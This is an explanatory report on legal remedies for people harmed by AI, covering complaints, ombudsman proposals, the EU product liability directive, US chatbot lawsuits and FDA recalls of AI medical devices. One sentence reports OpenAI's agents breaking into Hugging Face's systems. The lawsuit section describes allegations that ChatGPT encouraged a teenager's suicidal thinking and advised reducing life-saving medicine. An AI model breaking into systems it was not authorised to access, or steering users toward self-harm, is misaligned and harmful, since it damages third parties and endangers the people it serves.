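The case was easier than many AI cases because anyone could compare the screenshot with the airline's policy, whereas a credit score has no official correct value. Moffatt still waited 15 months for the money. C$812 is negligible to an airline unless other customers claim too, though the publicity probably cost Air Canada more.

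### Complaints that AI writes

AI is also changing who complains and how. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, Buck (2026) describes a complaint he received as chief executive of a British financial firm. It covered investment performance, data protection, the adviser's conduct and other matters. Some points needed proper investigation, while others rested on assumptions the firm could check fairly quickly. Buck couldn't tell whether AI had written it, but he argues that AI helps people express legitimate concerns and also produces long, authoritative-looking complaints with little evidence behind them.

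Investigators for New Zealand's ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies, are also seeing more and more complaints that appear to come from AI, he reports in the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026), published in October. These complaints can be too complex, dwell on trivial details or include false information, so they take longer to handle. He advises complainants to state clearly who the complaint is about, what that party did and what outcome they want.

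Neither gives numbers, and the British figures show no surge in complaints so far. Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service fell by 30% in 2025/26. Nearly all of the fall was in complaints about car loan commission and unaffordable lending. Complaints about unaffordable lending fell after the ombudsman began charging claims firms and other professional representatives to bring cases. Complaints that people brought without a representative rose by roughly a tenth, but some of those people would previously have used one.

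The problem could still grow, because AI has made complaints much easier to write but not to decide. The Financial Ombudsman Service lets its staff use AI for routine work but not to decide cases, and it spends an average of £1,174 on each case. At that rate, 10,000 extra complaints would cost about £11.7 million. Weak complaints can also reduce deterrence. A bank that faces a £650 fee might pay £200 to anyone who sends a convincing letter. If it pays people it treated well as readily as people it harmed, it saves less by being careful.

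But recourse also depends on complaints being easy to make. If people give up because they can't put a grievance into words, AI could raise the share of harmed people who get compensation. The courier could show a chatbot her bank's letter and ask what to do, and it might suggest checking her credit file. Charging her a fee to complain would discourage good complaints along with bad ones. A short form asking for the facts and the remedy she wants would discourage fewer good complaints.

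### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi proposed something close to an AI ombudsman in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They wanted a trusted third party, either a data protection authority or a new body, with the power to examine automated systems and the reasons for particular decisions. This would protect people when an explanation was impossible or too complex for them, without exposing companies' trade secrets.

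In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that the government explore an AI ombudsman to support people affected by AI, arguing that existing regulators only partly cover some areas, such as recruitment. The EU's AI Act goes less far. It lets people complain to the authorities that supervise AI products, but doesn't oblige those authorities to get them a remedy.

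These proposals don't specify what an AI ombudsman could order. The existing schemes suggest that it should be able to make providers hand over evidence and obey its decisions. Otherwise it would end up like the Article 21 bodies. It should also be able to make a provider look for other people affected by the same fault. That would go beyond the Financial Ombudsman Service's powers, but without it the scoring firm could correct the courier's record and leave the same error in other people's. Claims for physical injury would probably stay with the courts, since informal schemes are badly suited to valuing pain.

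An AI ombudsman would overlap with existing bodies, because organisations in every sector use AI. The courier could already complain to a financial ombudsman or a data protection authority, and a third body might only give those two another place to refer her. Some respondents to the British consultation feared this kind of referral between organisations. The Institute for Government's *The Ethics and Integrity Commission is right to review the ombuds landscape* welcomes the Commission's current review of the UK's many ombudsmen.

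The courier also has no reason to contact an AI ombudsman, because nobody has told her that AI was involved. It would therefore make more sense to leave AI cases with the existing schemes and create a new one only for gaps such as hiring. A single entry point could take any complaint and pass it to the right body, so people wouldn't need to know how an organisation had reached its decision.

For many complaints, an ombudsman's staff wouldn't need to understand the AI system, just as the Canadian tribunal didn't. To decide the courier's case, they would need to see the debt and ask her about it. But detecting a model that marks down everyone from one district would take statisticians and data on thousands of applicants, which several ombudsmen could share. An investigation can also miss a fault in the system as a whole. Australia's ombudsman examined the Robodebt welfare scheme in 2017, but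 the unlawful scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

An AI ombudsman would be harder to fund than the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can bill the firms it covers because they need the regulator's permission to operate and so appear on a list. Nobody has a complete list of the organisations that use AI. A government could charge only large developers, but the courier's problem came from a scoring firm's records and a bank's use of them, and a levy on developers would give neither the firm nor the bank a reason to take more care. Case fees would work better because they fall on whichever organisation the complaint is about. A fee could exceed the harm, since £650 is more than many people lose from a chatbot's mistake. This strengthens deterrence, but it could make small providers pay complainants off or stop offering a useful service.

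The remaining worry is capture, meaning that the ombudsman comes to serve the companies that fund it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a content review body that Meta created and funded. Appeals Centre Europe shows no obvious favour to Meta in its decisions. It disagreed with Meta on 52% of the removed posts it could review, and with TikTok on 49%. Article 21 bodies may even have an incentive to favour users, because users choose which body hears their dispute and the platform pays, so a body that finds for users will attract more work.

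Independent appointments and a compulsory levy would reduce both pressures, though the government could gain influence instead. Under the British bill, for example, the Treasury would appoint the chair of the Financial Ombudsman Service. Publishing decisions and results helps check either kind of influence. An AI ombudsman could follow the Financial Ombudsman Service, which publishes its final decisions, along with results for each firm with at least 45 complaints in the period.

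## What can a person injured by AI recover under product liability?

Ombudsmen are badly suited to valuing serious injuries, so most such claims go to court. If a product caused the injury, the claimant can often rely on product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from their defective products. The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to cover software and AI from 9 December 2026. Under the new rules, a person physically harmed by an AI system can win without knowing how the system works. The courier can't recover anything under these rules because she lost only a loan.

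### Liability without fault

Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. Product liability is usually strict, so a claimant doesn't have to show carelessness. The claimant does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

Suppose a man with diabetes uses an AI app that learns from his blood sugar readings and tells him how much insulin to inject. He usually takes 10 units before dinner. One evening the app tells him to take 14, his blood sugar falls too low, and he faints and breaks his wrist. If he had to prove fault, the company could reply that it had tested the app on thousands of patients and followed good engineering practice. Under strict liability, that reply doesn't help the company, but he still has to show that the app was defective and that the defect, rather than a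 skipped dinner, made him faint.

Strict liability suits AI because claimants don't have to prove fault, which would require knowing what a competent developer would have done differently. It also makes providers more likely to pay for the harm they cause, which gives them more reason to buy safeguards.

### What the new directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether installed on a phone or used over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Open-source software shared outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software.

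The directive allows compensation for:

- death and personal injury, including psychological harm that doctors recognise as a medical condition
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for work.

The man with diabetes could therefore recover his medical costs and lost wages. Whether he gets anything for pain depends on national law. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, claimants will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. Countries also can't cap the total a manufacturer has to pay.

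The work exclusions can produce odd results. If a faulty AI-controlled garage door crushed the courier's van, she could claim for the van only if she also used it outside work, such as to drive her children to school.

A harder limit is that product liability doesn't cover information. The recitals, which explain the European Union's reasons for the rules, state that information is not a product and cite the contents of an e-book as an example. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in 2021. An Austrian newspaper column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. A reader who did so for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the bad advice had nothing to do with the paper as a physical object.

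If a chatbot gives the same advice, the company could argue that the advice is information, just as it was in the newspaper. The reader could argue that the AI system is a product under the directive and that bad advice is a malfunction. The second argument seems stronger, since a chatbot does little except produce answers, and calling it a product would make little sense if its answers could never count as defects. But courts haven't ruled on this yet. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will clarify when software errors give people a claim.

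### When is an AI system defective?

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and who its users are. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as misuse by children or by someone who loses concentration. A warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe, so the app's maker couldn't escape liability by telling users to check every dose with a doctor.

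Liability is strict, but it covers only defects, and a mistake isn't always a defect. Suppose an AI system that reads scans misses 20 of every 1,000 cancers, while radiologists miss 50. A patient whose cancer it missed might argue that the system failed at its whole purpose, detecting cancer. The directive partly supports him, since courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. The company would reply that nobody is entitled to expect perfection from a system that misses fewer cancers than radiologists do.

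If the patient's argument always won, the safer option could cost its provider more. At €200,000 per missed cancer, the AI company would owe €4 million for its 20 misses. Radiologists generally pay only if they were careless. If they were careless in one in five of their 50 misses, they or their hospitals would owe €2 million. If the company's argument always won, the 20 patients would get nothing, even though, like the man Durán and Pozzi imagine, they were wrongly told they were healthy by a system that is reliable overall. The directive leaves the courts to decide how much error the public must accept, and this may matter more for AI than any other question it leaves to them.

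### Updates, learning and unknown defects

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product went on the market. This made sense for household products like kettles, but not for software that the manufacturer keeps changing. Under the new directive, the manufacturer remains liable for later defects caused by software under its control, including updates, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. It has control as long as it can supply updates.

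If the insulin app became dangerous after an update in March, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that the version it launched in January was safe. If it had released a fix that the man negligently failed to install, a court could reduce or refuse him compensation. A newer, safer version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If updates or continuous learning substantially change an AI system, the law treats it as newly placed on the market on the date of the change. An AI system released before 9 December 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial update.

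One defence could matter a great deal for AI. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge anyone could obtain, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance.

How useful this defence is to AI companies depends on what "discover" means. Anyone could have found the app's mistake by entering that man's readings and looking at the dose. If that counts, nearly every fault in an AI model is discoverable, and the defence would almost never work. But the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited, and a company might argue that no known method of testing would have led it to try those readings. If courts accepted that argument, companies could more easily defend models that are harder to test. Courts have so far been strict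 about the equivalent defence under the 1985 rules, and the recital on unexpected behaviour also weighs against accepting the argument.

Countries can also drop the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products.

### Whom to sue

An injured person can sue the company that made the product or the company that sells it under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable. A firm that puts its brand on an app built around another company's model would therefore be liable for the app, and the model's developer could be liable too if the model was the defective part. The claimant can recover the full amount from any of the liable companies and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

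If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the claimant can sue a company that stores and ships the product. A shop is liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same can apply to an online marketplace that gives customers the impression that it is the seller.

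None of these companies can use a contract to escape liability towards the injured person. However, a company that uses a small supplier's software component can agree not to recover the compensation from that supplier. This protects small suppliers but gives them less reason to be careful. Januschewsky, who builds his own apps with an AI coding tool, argues that product liability matters more to small Austrian software makers than the AI Act does.

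A hospital that uses a defective AI system usually isn't liable under product liability law, because it didn't make or supply the product. A patient who blames the hospital for choosing the system, or for following its advice blindly, has to prove fault under national law.

### Proof without seeing inside the model

The man with diabetes has his phone, his blood sugar readings and his hospital records, but the company has the test results, the logs and the model. Articles 9 and 10 of the directive address this imbalance.

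Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The man might ask for the record of how the app calculated his dose, the results of its safety tests and complaints from other users. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, so handing over millions of numbers from inside the model wouldn't necessarily be enough. The company could also use Article 9 to ask for the man's records of what he ate.

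Under Article 10, the court must presume part of the claimant's case in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose the evidence it has to | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
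| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for AI. Complexity can make proof excessively difficult, and the recitals give as examples machine learning and cases in which the claimant would have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The claimant has to argue that he faces this difficulty, but he doesn't have to prove it or describe the features of the AI system that cause it. He also has to show that a defect, or its role in his injury, is likely.

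The company can rebut every presumption. If its logs showed that the man had typed in the wrong reading, it might defeat his claim.

The second row will be less useful at first because lawmakers have delayed a core part of the AI Act. A missing log counts as a breach if safety law requires the product to keep one, but companies can't breach the delayed rules until they apply.

National laws also differ on disclosure of evidence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) compares the Danish and Finnish bills. The Danish bill lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents. The Finnish bill limits courts to deciding how a company presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for refusing to disclose it. A Finnish company that refused would still face the presumption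 that its product was defective, which may deter refusal more than a fine would.

### The refused loan

The directive doesn't cover the courier's losses, which lawyers call pure economic loss. She lost a loan because of her score, and perhaps the income she would have earned with a new van, but the score didn't injure her or damage anything she owned. The directive also leaves out discrimination and breaches of privacy, so if a model marked down everyone from one district, those applicants would have no claim under it either.

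She might argue that the refusal made her ill, since the directive covers recognised psychological harm. But she would have to show that the score lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court may well conclude that a credit score can be wrong without being unsafe.

The directive doesn't affect her rights under other laws. The most promising is EU data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the law. The scoring firm attached another woman's debt to her file, so she may have a good claim once she finds out about the error. However, the presumptions of Article 10 wouldn't apply to that claim.

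The gap will grow as people let AI agents spend their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive bans contracts that exclude liability, but this doesn't help those customers because the directive doesn't cover lost money. A company that sells an agent under its own brand would have to pay if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost their money.

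### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Many will miss the deadline. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had draft laws, seven that had taken only first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, where it knew of no public progress.

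Germany has since finished its law, which parliament passed in October. Nicolas describes it as the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. Austria had published a draft for consultation, but according to Januschewsky, its government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

Claimants can lose their case because of this delay. A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian injured by an AI app in January 2027 would have to rely on the old law if parliament still hadn't acted. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite it. The injured person might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but that would require a second lawsuit, and the company that made the app would pay nothing.

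The countries that have acted don't all offer claimants the same protection. The directive is supposed to prevent them from offering more or less than it does, except where it allows differences. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the most important presumption easier to obtain there. Reed Smith adds that courts may have to decide whether this is lawful.

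### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that product liability doesn't reach. It would have applied to fault-based claims against companies that use AI as well as those that make it. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output.

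This might have helped the courier, because the AI Act classes most credit scoring as high-risk. A court could have ordered the scoring firm to reveal how it matched debts to people. But the proposal didn't create a right to compensation for lost money where national law gave none, and she would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The argument resumed in October 2026, when the centrist parties that support the Commission's president split over it in a European Parliament debate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody praises a phone charger as innovative when it blows up, and that AI companies should be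 liable for harm just as the charger's manufacturer would be. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which aren't yet in force. The Commission takes a similar view. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, who heads its technology policy, repeatedly described the AI Act as enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

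The phone charger is a poor example for van Sparrentak's case, because the new directive already makes the manufacturer pay if an AI system burns down someone's house. The directive has gaps for lost money, discrimination and harm from systems not yet on the market. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can, and OpenAI might also argue that a model it was still testing had never reached the market.

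The AI Act doesn't fill these gaps for victims either, because regulators can fine a company that breaks it, but the fine doesn't go to the person the company harmed. Kokalari has a better point about timing and complexity, since companies are still adapting to the AI Act and a new directive would have to pass through 27 parliaments, several of which can't keep up with the current one. But a liability law requires no paperwork from a company that harms nobody, so people who want fewer rules but careful companies have some reason to prefer liability to detailed regulation. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

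### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and few legislatures have decided whether it covers software. If a chatbot doesn't count as a product, an injured person usually has to prove negligence. Companies can also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment.

American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had used an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the contents of the book weren't a product. But it accepted that charts for pilots could be, because people use them like a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be another. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia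 when it describes a mushroom, but it is more like the compass when it judges from a user's photo that a particular mushroom is safe.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not from the ideas its characters expressed. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

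Her distinction lets families sue over design choices without asking a court to judge what the chatbot said. It is hard to apply, though, because the chatbot's words usually cause the harm, and a company shapes those words through design choices such as how far the chatbot goes along with its user. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court reviewed the ruling.

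*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the same question in California. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued in August 2025 for strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help and that he had violated its terms by misusing it.

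Many similar suits have followed. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI that same week. Many of their claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta.

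Causation may be harder than the product question. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the link between a company's conduct and the death, though there are exceptions. Claims over advice about physical health avoid this difficulty. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medicine keeping her alive. The court in that case could compare a specific instruction with medical practice.

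Legislators have begun to answer some of these questions. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break its safety rules. In Congress, senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Federal law already blocks some suits over AI in medical devices.

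### Who pays when nobody can explain the harm

American claimants have less need for a rule like Article 9, because each side in a US lawsuit can already demand large amounts of evidence from the other before trial. California also has something close to a presumption. Once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But the claimant must prove causation first, and this is often the hardest part to prove when the model is opaque.

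The European presumptions go further, because they also affect who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose 100 people bring claims like that of the man with diabetes, and in each case the evidence makes it 60% likely that a defect in the app caused the injury. About 60 of them deserve compensation. If the court demands near certainty, as courts in some European countries do, all 100 lose. If it presumes a defect and a causal link, and the company can't rebut either, all 100 win and the company pays about 40 people it didn't harm.

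The company can reduce that number by keeping better records. If good logs would clear it in 30 of the 40 cases, and each claim is worth €20,000, the logs save it €600,000. A company that can reconstruct what its model did will win cases it would otherwise lose. The presumptions therefore make the provider bear much of the cost of opacity, which gives it a reason to understand its own system even if no user reads an explanation.

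According to an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026), the Federation of German Industries objects that the new rules upset a balanced system and invite abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret them narrowly and protect trade secrets better. The worry has some basis, given the 40 undeserved payments. But the company chose to sell a system it couldn't explain and can add the cost to the price, while the man with the broken wrist could do nothing about the gap in the evidence.

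The presumptions still require the claimant to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The directive gives no figure, but a court might well read "likely" as more than 50%. If the evidence in the same 100 cases made a defect only 30% likely, all 100 claimants could lose, including the 30 whom the app had harmed. Mental health claims may often fall into this group, because a person who becomes ill while using a chatbot will usually have had other troubles too, and no record of what the model did can show how the person would have fared without it.

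## What do medical device recalls show about repair after harm?

A court can make a company pay for an injury, but it usually leaves the product as it was. In a recall, the company repairs the product or takes it back, but the injured person gets no money. Medical devices are useful for studying how well recalls work for AI because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised devices containing AI since 1995 and publishes their recalls. Manufacturers have repaired many faults that no patient could have understood. The records are much less useful for estimating how many faults remain undiscovered.

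### From clearance to recall

Before a company can sell AI software in the United States that marks possible tumours on chest scans, it usually has to show the FDA that the software is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. This process, called 510(k) after a section of the law, doesn't normally require a trial with patients.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, of which 877 had come through 510(k). Only two had gone through premarket approval, which is for the riskiest devices and requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Another 22 had come through De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with no predicate.

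Comparing each device with an earlier one, called its predicate, saves time, but if nobody tested the predicate on patients, the manufacturer may not have to test the new device on them either. The rules also let a manufacturer use a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and found only three devices whose trials had measured results that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or returns to hospital.

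Once the software is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of problems. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have helped to cause, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Patients and individual doctors can report problems but don't have to. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, with a warning that a report doesn't prove the device caused the harm.

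If the company concludes that its software is at fault, it starts a recall. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that a recall is legally the "removal or correction" of a product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces. A correction can leave the product in place, so a software recall may be just an update or new instructions. Nearly all recalls are voluntary, though the FDA can order one if a company refuses to act on a danger to health.

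The FDA then sorts the recall into one of three classes:

- Class I: the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.
- Class II: it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: it is unlikely to harm anyone.

The company tells its customers what to do and reports its progress to the FDA. The FDA terminates the recall once it determines that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the devices.

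### How often manufacturers recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, counting a recall once for each device it covered, and 109 of the events concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

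Manufacturers began 79 of the 182 recalls (43.4%) within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of AI devices are recalled in their first year. The total share recalled then rises by about 1.6 percentage points a year over the next two years, and by less than one point a year over the two after that. Either use on the first real patients exposes faults that testing before sale missed, or people watch new devices more closely.

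At the end of the study, 108 events (59.3%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some of the faulty software may already have been fixed by then, since a company may send out a correction long before the FDA closes the file. But a patient or doctor looking at the database can't easily tell whether the repair or the paperwork is slow.

Devices without reported clinical validation, meaning a test on real patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) after Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Publicly traded companies may also sell more devices and have more staff recording complaints, in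 which case they would find more faults even if their devices were no more likely to be faulty.

### A second study with less certain results

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines Windecker's 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference shrank after adjustment for other device features. For a typical device, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study (95% range about 2% to 17%) and 3.7% with one (about 1% to 13%). The data therefore fit a large benefit from clinical studies or none at all.

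Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for one of those features, whether the device included hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. If devices with hardware also had fewer clinical studies, this could explain part of the link that Lee and colleagues found. Some recalls of "AI devices" also have little to do with AI. A scanner with an AI feature counts as an AI device even if the manufacturer recalls it because a part might fall on the patient.

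Ren and colleagues most emphasize use problems, in which people didn't use the device as the manufacturer expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported use problem. In the adjusted model, devices with such a problem had 3.3 times the risk of recall, with a range from 0.97 to 10.7. For one combination of circumstances, the model gave a 48.8% chance of recall within a year, but the range was 9.8% to 98.3%, which rules out very little.

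The researchers also recorded only whether a problem had ever been reported, so some of the reports may have come after the recall. Chen and colleagues examined the causes manufacturers gave for 162 recalls. The manufacturers blamed software design for 68 and use error for only two, and were still investigating 37. These findings may be compatible, because confusing software can lead people to misuse it.

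| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 | 878 |
| Unit of count | Each pairing of a recall with a device | Each recalled device, once | Each recall |
| Result | 182 events, 60 devices | 43 devices | 162 recalls |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies counting different units, but Lee and colleagues also found 17 more recalled devices than Ren and colleagues. They studied 47 more devices, and their data ran three months later. At Ren's recall rate of about 5%, the extra devices would add only two or three recalled ones, and the extra three months probably don't explain the other 14 or so. The teams probably also matched recalls to devices differently. A patient who wanted to know how often manufacturers recall AI devices would find two answers, 4.8% from Ren and 6.3% from Lee.

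### Repair without understanding

When a recall works, users get a safer device without having to know what was wrong with it. The hospital with the chest-scan software only has to install an update. The correction also reaches every customer, including those who never noticed a problem. The Financial Ombudsman Service couldn't offer the courier this kind of correction, because it can't change a bank's procedures.

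A recall doesn't always need a complaint, either. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren's study, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or in the safety notices that manufacturers publish in Europe. Some of these manufacturers probably found the faults themselves. Others may have acted on reports that the researchers missed, because the researchers searched by device and manufacturer names, which people can misspell when they file reports.

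### Safety or silence

Of the 903 devices, 804 had no matching report and no recall. Many of them are probably safe, and some may have few users. But an AI system's mistakes are often hard to trace to it. If the chest-scan software misses a tumour, the patient's doctor may discover the cancer a year later and never think of the software.

Suppose an update makes the software miss 40 of every 1,000 tumours instead of 20, and 200 hospitals each use it on 50 patients with tumours a year. Each hospital's misses rise from one a year to two, which is too small a change for anyone there to notice, but the total across all the hospitals rises from 200 to 400. A company that collected results from every hospital would see this immediately, while one that waited for complaints might never find out.

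Something similar happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Independent researchers had to use a hospital's records to establish this. The model wasn't an FDA-cleared device, so a count of recalls would not have included it.

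Recall counts can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls, so a company that fixed faults through such updates would look the same in their data as a company without any. If hospitals chose suppliers by how few recalls they had, they would reward companies for not looking for faults, the kind of distortion O'Neill warned about.

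### What the patient gets

When a company recalls chest-scan software, it notifies its customers, the hospitals, so a patient whose tumour the software missed may never hear about it. Even if the hospital installs the correction on the same day, her old scan still carries the wrong result until somebody runs it again. A new reading of the scan could matter more to her than the repair, but a recall doesn't guarantee one.

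Sleep apnoea machines aren't AI devices, but they show that patients can miss a recall even when they have the product at home. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of these machines and other breathing devices because the foam inside could break down and patients might inhale the pieces. Chen and colleagues cite the case as an example of how slowly companies can start a recall. In March 2022 the FDA ordered Philips to do more to notify patients, because many still hadn't heard about the recall.

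The FDA can sometimes order a manufacturer to repair, replace or refund a dangerous device, but it can't make the manufacturer compensate people for their injuries, so they have to sue. In 2024 Philips agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle injury claims over its recalled breathing machines, without admitting fault.

### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

Whether an injured patient can sue depends partly on how the device reached the market. US law bars states from setting requirements for a medical device that differ from the FDA's or add to them. Manufacturers argue that a lawsuit under state law imposes such a requirement, because a jury that finds a design defective is in effect demanding a different design.

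In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected this argument for a device cleared through 510(k). Lora Lohr had needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed, and she sued Medtronic for negligence and strict liability. The Court reasoned that in a 510(k) review the FDA mainly checks whether a device is equivalent to an older one, and doesn't impose a particular design. It noted that these reviews took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

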